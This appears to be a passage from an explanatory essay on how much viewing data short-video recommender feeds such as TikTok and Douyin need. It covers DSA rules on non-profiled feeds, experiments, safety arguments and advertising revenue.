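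Research on film recommendations gives some reason for optimism. In 2009, Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov of Microsoft adapted several leading methods from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, and reported little loss of accuracy. They added noise while the system learned which films go together, then used each person's own ratings to make recommendations. The second step needs the person's real data to make the recommendations personal, but it could run on their phone. Short videos are a harder case because there are far more of them and new ones arrive constantly.

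### Switching profiling off

The DSA requires TikTok to offer a feed without profiling. According to TikTok's announcement of the option (2023), this feed shows popular videos from the user's area and around the world, while the Following and Friends feeds run in date order.

The non-personalised option doesn't use viewing history to choose videos, but this makes the feed considerably less relevant. In the VK tests, the personalised model was between 3 and 13 times as good as a list of popular clips at putting the right videos near the top. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the usefulness of a completely non-personalised feed "quite debatable". The option also doesn't stop TikTok from recording what people watch.

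In a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations (*Contesting personalized recommender systems*). The share who actually opt out is likely to be lower, because people often leave settings unchanged even when they say they would change them.

Platforms can make a non-profiled feed hard to reach, so low use of it would not prove that people prefer profiling. In 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court, arguing that Facebook and Instagram hid the option and went back to the profiled feed each time someone opened the app. The court found that Meta had broken the DSA's rules on recommender choices, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). EDRi's *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026) similarly accuses Google of making YouTube's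 option counter-intuitive and difficult to access.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment that gave Douyin users an incentive either to turn off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin significantly less than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app showed no significant change in use after the experiment, so a break from the usual feed doesn't seem to explain the result.

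*A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) appears to describe the same trial and adds that participants turned off the algorithm by logging out, so they lost access to their accounts as well as the personalised feed. The participants were university students and members of the general public, and 14-year-olds might react differently.

### Is a feed without profiling less safe?

The platforms' best argument for using personal data is that they need it to protect users. Hales and Hawkins make this case in detail, warning that non-personalised feeds can expose people to more spam, abuse and misinformation, and that a platform can't apply age-appropriate safeguards without knowing something about the user.

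A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election partly supports them. Guess and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 2023, gave some adult users a feed in date order. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less content that was uncivil on Facebook. They also spent much less time on both platforms.

A feed in date order shows whatever people have just posted, whereas TikTok's non-personalized feed shows popular videos that have passed moderation. A moderator has to examine the video itself to decide whether it is spam or encourages self-harm, but doesn't need the viewer's history. Age limits and rules against runs of sad videos need only the viewer's age group and the topics of the last few videos. If a girl has asked not to see diet videos, the platform has to store that request, but not the months of viewing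 that led to it.

Hales and Hawkins are right that banning all use of personal data would prevent these protections, and they suggest limiting what companies can use the data for instead. Their argument supports keeping a user's age group and a few stated choices much more strongly than it supports keeping a year of watch times.

The loss of quality is a more serious concern, especially for a teenager with a rare illness or an unusual hobby. A feed based on her last few hundred views would suit her much better than one that used no viewing history, and it would still use far less data than Douyin's system.

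### Adverts matched to the video

A contextual advert depends on what someone is watching now rather than on their viewing history. A skin-care company could pay to appear after videos about acne, whoever the viewer is. The platform may also use a search term, a rough location and basic technical data such as device type.

Contextual adverts protect privacy less than they seem to on a personalised feed. If the girl gets acne videos because she lingered on them last week, an advert matched to those videos is also based on her profile. Contextual adverts avoid profiling only if the feed does too. They also don't cover creator promotion, which the German audit by Solarova and colleagues found to be the main kind of advertising in minors' feeds.

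Estimates of the lost revenue vary widely. In 2019, Google switched off third-party cookies for some visitors to large publishers' websites and reported that advertising revenue fell by 52% on average. The same year, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti estimated that having a visitor's cookie raised a publisher's revenue by about 4%. Both figures are for websites that relied on tracking by outside companies, while TikTok has its own viewing data.

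TikTok has less money at stake with minors in the EU, because it already promises not to use their activity to personalise adverts and seems to show them few formal adverts. Running the feed on less personal data would matter more in the United States and Canada.

### Better videos or more viewing?

How much data a feed needs depends on what the feed is for. Douyin's engineers judged longer histories largely by how much time people spent in the app and how many videos they finished. In another live test, Huang and colleagues added a summary of people's long histories to the system that selects adverts on the Chinese app Weixin, and the value of the resulting sales rose by 1.61%. Such gains are worth a lot of money to a large company, but they don't show that viewers liked the videos or adverts any better.

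A platform could test whether its feed needs older viewing records by basing some randomly chosen users' recommendations on only their latest 500 views, then asking them and a comparison group how much they enjoyed what they saw. If the limited group watched for less time but was equally satisfied, the older records would be helping the company lengthen sessions without making users more satisfied. If satisfaction fell too, the platform would have a good reason to keep more of those records.

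Someone would still have to decide how much loss in recommendation quality is acceptable. Leysen and colleagues point out that technical choices like this determine which data counts as "necessary", and that the law doesn't specify how to make them. If the target were 98% of the quality achieved with all the data, a regulator could order a service like Netflix to stop using half of its viewing histories. A platform allowed to insist on 100%, or to measure quality by minutes watched, could justify keeping almost all its data.
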